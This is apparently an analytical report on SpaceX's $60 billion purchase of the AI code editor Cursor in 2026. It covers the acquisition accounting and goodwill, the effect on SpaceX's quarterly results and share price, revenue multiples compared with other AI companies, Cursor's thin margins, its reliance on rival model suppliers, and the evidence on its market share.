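Windsurf is the most similar company, since it also made an AI code editor. OpenAI negotiated to buy it for about $3 billion. After those talks failed, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its engineers, and another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor a year later was about 25 times as large as Google's deal, but SpaceX got a whole company with far more customers.

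*The AI Capital Markets Are Rewriting Every Rule in Venture History*, an anonymous web page, describes the Scale AI and Adept deals as a way to bypass antitrust law. The page offers little support for this, but companies do have an incentive to use such deals, because hiring people and taking a non-exclusive license often does not trigger the notification that a full purchase requires. Regulators may still treat such a deal as a merger, as Britain's competition authority did in 2024 when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another AI startup, though it then cleared the deal. SpaceX bought Cursor outright and had its antitrust clearances within two months, so a full purchase is not necessarily slow.

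The xAI figure includes the social network X, which Musk valued at $33 billion in 2025. After subtracting that amount, the figure would still be more than three times Cursor's $60 billion price.

### The most exact claims

The three rankings support the following statements about Cursor, as of early December 2026:

- **Technology companies:** it is the third-largest completed acquisition by equity value at completion, after VMware and Activision Blizzard. This counts employees' awards, makes no adjustment for inflation, and leaves out media and telecom targets and mergers under one controlling owner.
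- **Venture-backed startups:** it is the largest acquisition at market prices by a buyer that did not already share a controlling owner with the startup.
- **AI companies:** it is the second-largest acquisition after xAI, and the largest of an AI application company.

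## August to December 2026: the purchase in SpaceX's accounts and share price

SpaceX's accounts for July to September 2026 are the first to include Cursor, which SpaceX owned for the last 48 of the quarter's 92 days. The amount a buyer records for such a purchase generally differs from the headline price, because accounting rules measure the price differently from the merger contract.

### Why the recorded price differs from $60 billion

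The contract converted $60 billion into shares at a seven-day average price of $129.16, but American accounting rules value the shares at the market price on 14 August, the day the purchase closed. SpaceX issued about 391 million shares at completion, so each dollar by which that day's price differs from the average changes the recorded purchase price by about $0.4 billion. Those shares would be worth $50.5 billion at the average price, $48.9 billion at $125 and $52.8 billion at $135.

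SpaceX's share price was moving by at least that much in August. The second-quarter results, published on 4 August, sent the shares down 11%, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026).

The rules also allow a discount for shares that the law temporarily bars from sale on the stock exchange, such as the unregistered shares that Cursor's owners received. A 5% discount would lower the recorded price by about $2.5 billion. A lock-up that the sellers agreed to only by contract does not justify a discount.

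Employees' awards make a larger difference. The buyer counts the part that employees earned before completion as price, and the rest as pay for future work. Suppose a Cursor engineer held an award worth $1 million that vested over four years, and had worked one of those years by August. SpaceX would add $250,000 to the purchase price and record the other $750,000 as an expense over the next three years.

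Cursor's options and unearned stock awards made up about $9.5 billion of the $60 billion, or roughly $9 billion after an allowance for the options' exercise prices. If employees had already earned a third of that, about $3 billion would count as part of the purchase price and $6 billion as future pay.

Under the same rule, a buyer generally records ordinary shares as pay if a founder has to keep working at the company to keep them. Some of Cursor's staff signed "revest" agreements, which usually impose this condition. If three founders had each put half of a $2.7 billion stake under these agreements, SpaceX would record another $4 billion as pay instead of as part of the purchase price.

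Together, these adjustments suggest a recorded price of $45 billion to $56 billion. Later changes in SpaceX's share price do not affect this figure.

### Goodwill

SpaceX next divides the recorded price among the things it bought. Cash and equipment are simple to value. Software, customer relationships and the brand are harder because Cursor built them itself, so SpaceX has to estimate what each would be worth to another buyer, usually from the income it should bring in. SpaceX records the rest of the price as goodwill. It reports the split in a note to its accounts and can revise it for up to a year, until August 2027.

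Earlier purchases of software companies give a rough idea of the proportions. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and assigned about 17% of that to identifiable intangible assets such as software and customer relationships. Salesforce assigned about 23% of the $27 billion it paid for the messaging service Slack to such assets. The following estimate for Cursor is illustrative and is not SpaceX's own split. It assumes that these assets make up 20% of a recorded price of $50 billion.

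| Estimated item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Recorded price | 50.0 |
| Cursor's net assets in January 2026, mostly cash | −2.6 |
| Software, customer relationships and brand | −10.0 |
| Future tax linked to those intangible assets | +2.1 |
| Goodwill | 39.5 |

The tax item arises because the companies designed the merger to be tax-free. SpaceX keeps Cursor's existing tax values for the assets, so it cannot deduct the $10 billion from its taxable profits as the software ages. The accounts therefore include a tax liability of 21% of that amount, based on the federal rate, which increases goodwill. If the recorded price were $45 billion to $56 billion and the proportions stayed the same, goodwill would be roughly $35 billion to $45 billion.

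Such a large share is normal and does not show that SpaceX overpaid. Accounting rules do not let a buyer list a team of employees as a separate asset, so the team's value is counted in goodwill. Morningstar saw the purchase as a quick way to bring in people who could refine Grok for coding. If that is right, much of what SpaceX wanted from Cursor is in goodwill, along with any benefit from combining the editor with SpaceX's data centers.

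SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, not counting marketable securities. If Cursor still had its $2.7 billion in cash, that would be about 5% of the total.

The $60 billion purchase of Cursor probably added about $40 billion of goodwill to SpaceX's accounts. The $250 billion xAI merger added no new goodwill because Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX carried over xAI's assets at their existing book values.

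### The third-quarter results

SpaceX renamed its AI business "Super Intelligence" in the third quarter, and the segment brought in more than half of the company's revenue. The quarter's figures come from Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

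| SpaceX, $ billion | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Starlink and other connectivity revenue | 4.3 | 5.25 |
| Revenue, whole company | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| AI operating profit or loss | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Operating profit or loss, whole company | −0.14 | 2.79 |
| Net profit or loss | −0.54 | 4.40 |
| AI capital spending | 15.8 | 16.4 |

Gerut reports that analysts had expected AI revenue of $6.47 billion. AI revenue had been $813 million a year earlier. Net profit was $1.6 billion higher than operating profit, so more than a third of net profit came from outside ordinary operations, through items such as investment income and taxes.

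The AI segment's capital spending was still more than twice its revenue. Craig Moffett of MoffettNathanson argued that SpaceX needed AI customers outside the technology industry to justify building so much. Cursor might help because it sells to many kinds of businesses. But EconoTimes points out that SpaceX did not identify its AI customers' industries or say how much revenue came from outside technology.

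### How much of the AI revenue came from Cursor

Gerut lists the Cursor purchase, computing leases and Grok among the causes of the growth in AI revenue, but gives no separate figure for Cursor. Cursor's contribution was limited by the 48 days SpaceX had owned it. At its June annualized revenue of about $4 billion, it would have brought in about $0.53 billion in that time. The next table shows the result if Cursor's revenue had grown since June.

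| Cursor's annualized revenue, $ billion | Revenue over 48 days, $ billion | Share of AI revenue | Share of the $5 billion increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 7% | 11% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 14% | 21% |
| 12 | 1.58 | 21% | 32% |
| 38 | 5.00 | 66% | 100% |

Cursor would have needed annualized revenue of $38 billion to account for the whole increase. Even if its sales had doubled since June, about four-fifths of the increase would have come from other sources.

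Most of it probably came from renting out computing capacity. Cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's second-quarter revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Next Web reports that one customer, "Customer B", accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, or about $1.5 billion, and takes this customer to be Anthropic. At full price, Anthropic's contract would have brought in $2.5 billion over May and June, so if Anthropic is Customer B, it was evidently not yet paying full price for all of those two months.

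At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's payments for a full quarter would come to $3.75 billion, leaving $3.81 billion of the third quarter's AI revenue. The segment's other businesses, mainly X and Grok, brought in about $0.96 billion in the second quarter. If they stayed level, $2.85 billion remains for Cursor, Google's reported lease and any other new computing customers. Cursor could have brought in close to that much only if its annualized revenue had reached about $22 billion and the other new leases had brought in almost nothing. Its revenue was much more likely between $0.5 billion and $1 billion.

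Investors also gave most of the credit to the leases. Rogers (2026), in *SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, reports that Will Rhind, who runs the fund company GraniteShares, said computing contracts were turning into revenue faster than many people had expected. GraniteShares sells a fund that doubles the daily movements of SpaceX's shares, which gave Rhind a reason to be enthusiastic about SpaceX, but not to credit the leases rather than Cursor.

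Cursor's effect on profit is harder to estimate, but it was probably negative. Cursor was still burning cash in April, and the purchase added two expenses that require no cash. SpaceX must spread the cost of Cursor's software and customer relationships over their useful lives, and it must record the unearned awards as pay. If those assets are worth $10 billion and last five to ten years, and $6 billion of awards are earned over three years, the two expenses would total $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion for the 48 days. That is about as much as the AI segment's operating profit of $431 million.

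Companies usually leave both expenses out of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and certain other costs. SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA for the quarter was $8.8 billion, more than three times its operating profit. Most of that gap comes from the costs of SpaceX's own equipment and staff, but Cursor will look more profitable by adjusted EBITDA than by operating profit while the two expenses last.

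The fourth quarter will be the first to include Cursor in full. At the June rate, Cursor would contribute $1 billion of revenue.

### The share price after completion

Cursor's former owners gained at first. SpaceX's share price was about $150 on 19 October and closed at $147.79 the next day, just before the results, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026). Rogers reports that it was up more than 9% on the morning of 21 October, which puts it at about $161.

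| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price, $ | Shares issued at completion, $ billion | Including all awards and options, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day average, 5 to 13 August | 129.16 | 50.5 | 60.0 |
| 19 October | about 150 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| 20 October, close | 147.79 | 57.8 | 68.6 |
| 21 October, morning | about 161 | 63.0 | 74.8 |

The issued shares had gained about $12.5 billion in a little over two months. Their value in billions of dollars on any later date is the share price multiplied by 0.391.

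Most of Cursor's former owners could not yet sell their shares. Fortune (2026) reported in August that about 900 million SpaceX shares held by other early shareholders were due to come out of lock-up after the third-quarter results. That is more than SpaceX sold in its June offering. If many of those holders sell, Cursor's former owners will bear part of any fall in the price before they can sell.

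The rise in the share price is weak evidence that Cursor was a good purchase. From the August average to the close on 20 October, SpaceX's market value grew by about $250 billion, more than four times the price of Cursor. The jump on 21 October followed strong results for computing and Starlink, and an earnings call on which Musk talked about a possible merger with Tesla. Any effect of Cursor is too small to separate from the other influences on the share price.

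ABC News put SpaceX's value on 20 October at nearly $1.95 trillion, which is consistent with using the July share count, from before the purchase. Using the October count, which includes the new shares issued for Cursor, the value was about $2.01 trillion. The new shares reduced the quarter's profit of 35 cents a share by only about half a cent, because SpaceX averages its share count over the quarter and the new shares existed for only half of that time.

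### What a write-down would show

SpaceX must test goodwill for a loss of value at least once a year, and sooner if something suggests a loss, instead of reducing it gradually. The test compares what a part of the company is worth with the amount recorded for it in the accounts. If the part is worth less, SpaceX must write off the difference, up to the full amount of the goodwill. American accounting rules do not allow it to reverse a write-down later.

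The size of any write-off depends heavily on which part of the company SpaceX tests for impairment. Suppose Cursor's value falls from $50 billion to $10 billion. If SpaceX tests Cursor alone and carries it at $50 billion, it must write off $40 billion. But suppose it tests the whole AI business, which it carries at $120 billion and which might be worth $400 billion before the loss. SpaceX then writes off nothing, because the business is still worth $360 billion, more than its carrying value.

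The second case is plausible because the accounts include xAI at its old book value rather than at the $250 billion merger value. That leaves a large cushion, so Cursor could fail without causing a write-down. Conversely, a collapse in the price of computing capacity could force SpaceX to write off Cursor's goodwill even if the editor was doing well.

A write-down also would not prove that the price was too high in August 2026. In 2028, for example, Cursor might lose access to an important model or face a much better competitor, which could lead to a write-down even if the price was reasonable when SpaceX paid it. The write-down would not cost SpaceX any cash, since it has already issued the shares.

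A write-down would also be a poor measure of SpaceX shareholders' losses, because the recorded price depends on SpaceX's own share price. At Morningstar's June estimate of $62 a share, the 391 million shares were worth about $24 billion, but the accounts would record them at about $50 billion. If that estimate was right and Cursor turned out to be worth $25 billion, SpaceX might write off $25 billion even though its existing shareholders had received fair value for the shares issued.

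AOL's purchase of Time Warner is an extreme example. The combined company wrote off almost $100 billion of goodwill and other intangible assets in 2002, one of the largest losses in business history. But AOL had paid with its own shares at close to dot-com bubble prices, so its old shareholders were probably better off owning part of Time Warner than they would have been with AOL alone. Time Warner's shareholders bore much of the loss.

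A write-down would be stronger evidence that SpaceX overpaid if SpaceX tested Cursor's value separately and the write-down came within a year or so of the purchase's completion, because less could have changed by then.

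## What the price implied about AI application companies

The $60 billion price that SpaceX and Cursor fixed in April 2026 was about 30 times Cursor's latest reported annualized revenue. Cursor's revenue then roughly doubled, so by June the price was about 15 times revenue. Some analysts took the price as evidence that companies built on other firms' AI models can be very valuable. Others thought it mostly reflected what SpaceX lacked and its ability to pay in shares.

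### Cursor's valuations and revenue

Cursor's annualized revenue was about $100 million in January 2025, according to Silicon Canals. *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts it at $500 million in May 2025, $1 billion that October and more than $2 billion in February 2026. The next table compares each valuation with the latest revenue figure reported at the time.

| Date | Event | Valuation, $ billion | Annualized revenue, $ billion | Revenue multiple |
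|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Series B round | 2.5 | 0.1 | 25 |
| June 2025 | Series C round | 9.9 | 0.5 | 20 |
| November 2025 | Series D round | 29.3 | 1.0 | 29 |
| April 2026 | Talks with investors | 50 | 2.0 | 25 |
| April 2026 | SpaceX's option | 60 | 2.0 | 30 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX uses the option | 60 | about 4 | 15 |

Until June 2026, investors valued Cursor at between 20 and 30 times its revenue. Its valuation rose 24-fold in about fifteen months, mainly because its revenue rose 20-fold. SpaceX's price was at the top of that range, so it looks less extraordinary relative to revenue than it does in dollars.

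The $50 billion valuation discussed in April excluded the new investment, according to Temkin (2026) in *Sources: Cursor in talks to raise $2B+ at $50B valuation*. November's $29.3 billion valuation included the money raised in that round. Adding the planned $2 billion to the April valuation gives $52 billion, so SpaceX offered about $8 billion, or 15%, more than the company would have been worth after the investment. Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) reports a valuation slightly above $50 billion, which would make the gap a little smaller.

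Accounts differ on how firm that round was. Temkin's sources said investors had offered more than Cursor wanted to raise, and Bloomberg called the talks advanced. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy, writes that investors declined to put in more money. Temkin's and Bloomberg's reports are more convincing because they name the investors and date from 17 April, four days before SpaceX announced its option. SpaceX's offer is enough to explain why the round never closed. Still, people close to a funding round have reasons to say it is popular, and a valuation under discussion is weaker evidence than one that investors have paid.

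### Three revenue figures and three multiples

Reports of the purchase put Cursor's annualized revenue at $2 billion, $2.6 billion or $4 billion, and the price at 30, 23 or 15 times revenue. The $2 billion figure is from February, and the $4 billion figure is the total by June. Amplifying, a firm that tracks AI tools for developers, traces the June figure to Forbes, and Lazarus gives the same total.

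The $2.6 billion in annualized revenue covers only business customers. Nordqvist, citing a Reuters report based on company data, divides the $60 billion by this figure and gets 23. This ratio compares the price of the whole company with about two-thirds of its sales. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) gives $2.6 billion as Cursor's annualized revenue without saying that it excludes individual developers.

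If individuals accounted for the other $1.4 billion in June, business customers brought in 65% of revenue, slightly more than the roughly 60% that The Next Web (2026) reported in April. The rise makes sense because Cursor was growing fastest among businesses.

SpaceX agreed to the price in April, so the multiple of 15, based on June revenue, is too low, and the multiple of 30, based on February revenue, is somewhat too high. If revenue doubled at a steady rate between February and June, it was about $2.8 billion in mid-April. Bao's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese article on Cursor's rise, cites a report of $2.7 billion from the same spring. On either figure, SpaceX agreed to pay a little over 20 times revenue.

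SpaceX was also paying for expected growth. Cursor forecast more than $6 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, according to Temkin, and Bao writes that some investors hoped for more than $7 billion. At $6 billion, the price would be 10 times revenue. Cursor's annualized revenue had already grown from $2 billion to $4 billion by June, so the forecast seems plausible.

All of these figures are unaudited and come from the company, its investors or unnamed sources. Cursor's actual sales over a full year were also much lower. If revenue grew steadily between the reported figures, Cursor sold roughly $0.9 billion in the year to February 2026 and $1.7 billion in the year to June. The price was about 70 times the first amount and 35 times the second.

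Using enterprise value, about $57 billion, instead of equity value lowers the multiples only slightly, from 30 to 29 and from 15 to 14.

### Other AI companies and listed software

Investors had already paid higher multiples for other AI application companies. The next table lists each company's last funding round before SpaceX announced its option, with revenue reported around the same time. Cognition sells Devin, an AI coding agent, and owns the parts of Windsurf that Google did not take. Replit and Lovable let people create software by describing it. Harvey sells AI tools to law firms, and Sierra sells customer service agents.

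| Company | Round | Valuation, $ billion | Annualized revenue, $ billion | Approximate multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | September 2025 | 10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Cognition | September 2025 | 10.2 | about 0.15 | 70 |
| Harvey | March 2026 | 11 | 0.19 | 58 |
| Replit | March 2026 | 9 | about 0.25 | 36 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 852 | 24 | 36 |
| Lovable | December 2025 | 6.6 | 0.20 | 33 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27 |

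The smaller companies' revenue figures are rough, and an error of $50 million would greatly change some of the multiples. But all five application companies had multiples above Cursor's probable April multiple of just over 20. If investors had used Cursor as a benchmark, it would have supported lower valuations. At 20 times revenue, Harvey would be worth $3.8 billion instead of $11 billion.

The differences are reasonable because a company with $100 million of revenue can double its sales more easily than one with $2 billion. Harvey and Sierra also sell to professions and departments where the frontier labs had no product as popular as Claude Code.

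Anthropic's figures changed in the same way as Cursor's. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in US Business AI Spend* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $30 billion in April, roughly double its February figure. Its February valuation was 27 times revenue at the time, but about 13 times the April figure. A multiple for a company growing this fast therefore means little without the dates of both the price and the revenue figure.

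Listed software companies were much cheaper, with most trading at less than ten times annual revenue in 2026. CrowdStrike's $43.9 billion offer for Zscaler was about 13 times the $3.3 billion in sales Zscaler had forecast for its year to July. Cursor's June multiple was only slightly higher, though its revenue was doubling in months while Zscaler's was growing by roughly a quarter a year. Cursor looks cheap beside Zscaler on growth alone, but not on profit, because Zscaler keeps more than three-quarters of its revenue after the cost of running its service.

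Google paid a higher multiple for Wiz than SpaceX did for Cursor, at about 45 times annualized revenue when the companies agreed on the deal in 2025. It also paid in cash, a safer form of payment than SpaceX used. Wiz was a security company with ordinary software margins and, unlike Cursor, did not depend on a rival's AI models.

None of the rounds in the table can show whether the Cursor price affected other valuations, because investors agreed on all of them before 21 April. Later rounds could, and those after 16 June would give the clearest evidence, since SpaceX had by then committed to buying Cursor. A higher valuation in such a round would still need evidence linking it to Cursor, such as an investor citing the price as a benchmark. Digital Applied's *SpaceX Buys Cursor for $60B* (2026), a consultancy's analysis from June, describes the purchase as part of a wave of mergers among coding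 tools but names no investor or company that used the price as a benchmark.

Spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July, according to card and payment data from more than 85,000 American businesses described in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Anthropic's growth in dollars stalled in the same quarter. A later fall in application companies' valuations could therefore reflect weaker demand for AI and have nothing to do with Cursor.

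### The case that Cursor's growth justified the price

Before SpaceX's offer, Ara Kharazian, the economist at the corporate card company Ramp, was already citing Cursor as evidence against the idea that only companies that train models will capture the value of AI. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on spending by 50,000 companies, notes that Cursor's annual revenue grew from $1 million to $2 billion in 26 months using other companies' models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who sat on Cursor's board, told Garfinkle that, allowing for how little money it had raised, Cursor was the fastest-growing company his firm had ever seen. Casado's firm owned part of Cursor, but data from Brex, another card company, also show rapid growth. Fortune (2025) reports that Brex customers spent 1,000% more on Cursor in 2025 than the year before, and that Cursor was the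 only vendor in Brex's data whose sales grew every month.

Such growth can justify a high multiple. Suppose SpaceX wanted a 15% annual return and expected Cursor to be worth six times its revenue in 2031, like an ordinary mature software company. Cursor would have to be worth about $121 billion in five years, which requires about $20 billion of revenue. Starting from $4 billion, its revenue would have to grow by 38% a year, which is fast but far slower than its pace in early 2026.

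Granda, who was otherwise critical of the deal, called the multiple of 30 "rich but not irrational" for a developer tool that large companies were actually adopting. Others argued that customers would find it hard to leave. Leiphone's *市场份额从41%掉到26%，Cursor凭什么还值600亿？* ("Market share has fallen from 41% to 26%, so why is Cursor still worth $60 billion?") quotes Ma Zheyuan, an AI product manager, who argued that once a company has connected Cursor to its code, testing systems and internal rules, changing tools means rebuilding much of how its programmers work.

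There is some evidence against this. Garfinkle reports that a startup called Valon publicly dropped Cursor in February 2026, and that a Cursor investor said several startups in his portfolio were moving away from it. A small startup has less to rebuild than a bank with thousands of programmers, so both accounts may be right, each about different customers. That would fit the growing share of Cursor's revenue from businesses.

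A larger problem with Kharazian's argument is that revenue doesn't measure how much value a company captures. If Cursor paid nearly all of its revenue to the companies that supplied its models, those companies captured most of the value.

### Margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, which for Cursor is mainly running AI models. Established software companies commonly keep about 75% or more. Temkin reports that Cursor's gross margin was negative until shortly before April 2026, meaning it spent more serving customers than they paid. One of its backers told Garfinkle in March that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business".

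By April, Cursor was making a slight gross profit. It made money on large companies but still lost money on individual developers. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists individual plans at $20 and $200 a month. Because the price is fixed, Cursor loses $10 if a subscriber on the $20 plan uses $30 worth of AI in a month.

Overall profit therefore depended on the mix of customers. Suppose, for example, that Cursor kept 20% of its $2.6 billion in revenue from businesses and lost 20% on its $1.4 billion from individuals. It would make $520 million on businesses and lose $280 million on individuals, leaving a gross margin of 6%.

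The next table shows why this matters for the price. It assumes annualized revenue of $4 billion and varies the gross margin.

| Gross margin | Annual gross profit, $ billion | $60 billion as a multiple of gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 300 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 60 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 30 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 20 |

A listed software company that trades at eight times revenue and has a 75% gross margin is valued at less than 11 times gross profit. SpaceX paid 15 times revenue for Cursor, which is roughly 300 times gross profit if Cursor's margin was still near 5% in June. The two valuations therefore look much closer when measured against revenue than against gross profit.

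Low margins also mean that Cursor has to grow faster. A business that keeps half as much of each dollar of revenue might be worth three times its revenue in 2031 instead of six. Cursor's revenue would then have to grow 59% a year for five years, to $40 billion, to give SpaceX its 15% annual return.

Cursor argued that its costs would fall. It had begun using its own model, Composer, and sent some requests to cheaper models such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Temkin's sources credited these changes with moving the gross margin above zero. Composer was built on Kimi, but according to Bao, Cursor said it had done more than 85% of the work behind the version it released in May 2026. When the purchase closed, Cursor (2026) wrote that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

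Cursor's margin improved from negative to slightly positive, which supports its answer. Its use of SpaceX's chips is weaker support, because SpaceX cannot rent those same chips to a customer such as Anthropic. Cursor's margin could therefore rise while SpaceX as a whole gained nothing.

### Dependence on suppliers that were also rivals

Anthropic could sell Claude Code for less than Cursor could charge for similar work. Suppose a heavy user needs AI that costs Anthropic $60 a month to run, and Anthropic sells that AI to companies like Cursor for $100. If each charged the user $80, Anthropic would make $20 and Cursor would lose $20. One venture capitalist told Garfinkle that Anthropic was trying to "drown out" Cursor in this way.

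Cursor and Anthropic had once needed each other. Bao cited an employee who said that Cursor's purchases made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue early on. Anthropic's executives had privately told Cursor that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major product. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had told all staff at an urgent meeting on 5 January that the company had to build its own models.

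Cursor also had reason to fear losing access to its suppliers' models altogether. Anthropic had restricted Windsurf's use of Claude models when OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. Granda had worried that SpaceX would limit customers' choice of models, but the suppliers could limit it too. IDC (2026) wrote on 3 September that OpenAI was withdrawing its models from Cursor while Anthropic was not. This supports the report on the jobs site Simplify that access to OpenAI's models ended on 12 November, if OpenAI announced its decision in the summer and gave notice.

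IDC thought Anthropic's reliance on SpaceX's data centers was a plausible reason for Anthropic to keep supplying Cursor. If so, Cursor gained a protection that other AI application companies lack. But Musk's ownership brought Cursor into his long-running conflict with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An independent Cursor might have kept OpenAI's models but had a less secure supply of Anthropic's.

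### Market share

By the most widely quoted measure, Cursor lost more than a third of its market share in the year before SpaceX bought it. Digital Applied reports that Cursor's share of Ramp customers' spending on AI coding tools fell from about 41% in June 2025 to 26% in May 2026. Anthropic's share rose to nearly 50%. Tech Jack Solutions attributes the figures to CNBC and notes that they cover only payments by Ramp's cardholders.

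Cursor's share fell from 41% to 26% even though its revenue grew about eightfold over roughly the same period. If Ramp's customers were typical, total spending on these tools must have grown more than twelvefold.

Ramp's customers were probably not typical. Large companies, where Cursor was growing best, tend to pay for software by invoice instead of by card, so the card data may overstate Cursor's losses. The same Anthropic subscription can cover both Claude Code and ordinary use of Claude, so it is hard to tell how much of a payment is for coding.

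Other data give very different pictures of Cursor's position:

| Data | Who or what they cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp card payments, June 2025 to May 2026 | Ramp's business cardholders | Cursor's share of spending fell from 41% to 26% |
| Ramp purchasing records, September 2026 | Companies that buy AI coding tools through Ramp's purchasing system | 95% use Cursor, down one point in a year |
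| Pragmatic Engineer survey, 2026 | Software engineers at small startups | 75% use Claude Code and 42% use Cursor |
| GitHub pull requests, one week in late 2026 | Public code changes marked as coming from an AI agent | 1.9 million from Claude Code, 286,000 from Codex, 107,000 from Cursor |

The 95% comes from Ramp, whose purchasing records cover a different group of companies from its card data. A company with one Cursor subscription counts the same as one with a thousand, so the figure can stay level while customers move most of their spending elsewhere. Ramp also reports that the "competitor switch rate" rose from 18% in June 2025 to 42% in August 2026. The term could mean customers leaving Cursor for rivals or joining it from them, so the rise could be bad or good for Cursor.

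The startup figures come from a survey by Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, as reported by COR Summit. They add up to more than 100% because many engineers use both tools. All six developers and founders whom Garfinkle interviewed also used several tools. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was more common at companies with more than 10,000 employees, where 56% used it. Small startups are therefore a poor guide to the large customers that made up most of Cursor's business.

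The GitHub figures, collected by Amplifying (2026), count proposed code changes. They leave out private projects, where companies keep most of their code, and work done in Cursor but submitted without an AI marker. They therefore understate Cursor's use, probably by a lot. But marked changes from Cursor fell 10% over four weeks while those from Claude Code rose 19%, and a constant undercount would not explain these opposite trends.

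Oskar Schulz, Cursor's president, told Garfinkle that an editor was no longer the right form for a world in which AI could produce ten times as much code. Since 2024 Cursor had offered agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, and Schulz said 95% of its users now used them. That shows its customers had accepted the new way of working, though they could also work that way with Claude Code or Codex.

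None of these measures is good enough to give Cursor's true market share. Together, the card data, the startup survey and the GitHub counts make it very likely that Cursor was losing share to Claude Code by the time SpaceX bought it. They provide much less evidence about Codex, whose marked changes on GitHub also fell 10% over those four weeks.

### The case that SpaceX's needs set the price

Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Musk ranked Anthropic first among AI developers, followed by OpenAI, Google, the Chinese open models and then his own xAI, Leiphone reports. His ranking is unusually direct evidence of what SpaceX lacked, and it supports The Information's view in April that xAI could not catch up in coding by itself.

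Unlike an ordinary investor, SpaceX could also train its own models on Cursor's data. According to Bao, Musk wrote on X that recent versions of Grok had improved greatly after training on large amounts of this data. The data are worth most to a company that trains its own models and is behind its rivals. Tang Xiliu, a former Google engineer who now runs an AI company, told Leiphone that SpaceX paid the $60 billion more for a growth story and a strategic position than for Cursor's current business.

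SpaceX may have been the only buyer willing to pay this much. Microsoft considered buying Cursor but decided against a formal bid, and Cursor had turned down two approaches from OpenAI, Quartz reports. OpenAI's interest dates at least partly from early 2025, when investors valued Cursor at a few billion dollars, so it is weak evidence that Cursor was worth $60 billion a year later.

Defenders of the price can point to the April funding talks, in which Thrive, Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia discussed a value of about $52 billion. None of them had a failing coding model to repair. If their offer was serious, at most about $8 billion of the price, or 13%, was a premium for SpaceX's needs and for full control. That premium was modest, since buyers of listed companies often pay 20% to 40% over the market price.

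But all three of those investors already owned Cursor shares, and a higher valuation would make those shares look more valuable. Nvidia also sells chips to AI companies and gains when they have more money to spend. The three investors were discussing only a small stake, probably with the right to get their money back first, so they did not have to believe the whole company would sell for $52 billion.

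The price also depends on the value of the SpaceX shares used as payment. If Morningstar's estimate of $62 a share was right, Cursor's side received a package worth $29 billion in August, or about seven times the June revenue. That multiple would be close to what buyers pay for ordinary software companies.

SpaceX's needs probably don't account for most of the price, because several investors in the funding talks were willing to consider a value above $50 billion. Cursor's growth explains why they would consider that much, and SpaceX's needs help explain why it offered more and wanted the whole company. Neither factor shows whether Cursor would have been worth that much as an independent company with thin margins and a supplier that was winning its customers.

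### What one sale can show about other companies

A single negotiated sale shows only what price one buyer and one group of owners accepted. Cursor's owners preferred $60 billion to staying independent with $2 billion of new money when the company needed far more computing power, and SpaceX would have had to pay $10 billion to walk away. There was no auction, so it is unknown what a second buyer would have paid. Any other application company would have to find its own buyer with a similar need, and only a few large companies train AI models.

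Cursor was also an exceptional company, so its multiple is a poor guide to the value of other AI application companies. Salesforce's purchase of Fin, which makes an AI agent for customer service, was worth about $3.6 billion, one-seventeenth of Cursor's price. Many application companies will never attract an offer, and those that fail rarely appear in lists of deals.

The sale disproves the claim that a company built on other firms' models cannot become valuable. Even at $29 billion, Cursor's owners received about nine times the $3.3 billion the company raised in 2025. But they sold to a company that trains its own models, after concluding that Cursor had to do the same, so the sale only weakly supports the idea that an application company can prosper while it keeps buying its models from rivals.

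The revenue multiple is therefore less useful for valuing another company than the facts behind it. Suppose two companies each have $200 million of annualized revenue and are valued at 15 times that, or $3 billion. If one keeps 70% of its revenue after paying for its models and the other keeps 5%, the first makes $140 million a year before other costs and the second makes $10 million. To justify that price, the second would need a credible way to cut its model costs, or a buyer that wanted its data or customers enough to accept the losses.

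Cursor's future results will also be hard to apply to independent companies. SpaceX provides Cursor's computing power and can decide what to charge for it, and Anthropic has a reason to keep supplying Cursor that it would not have with most other customers.
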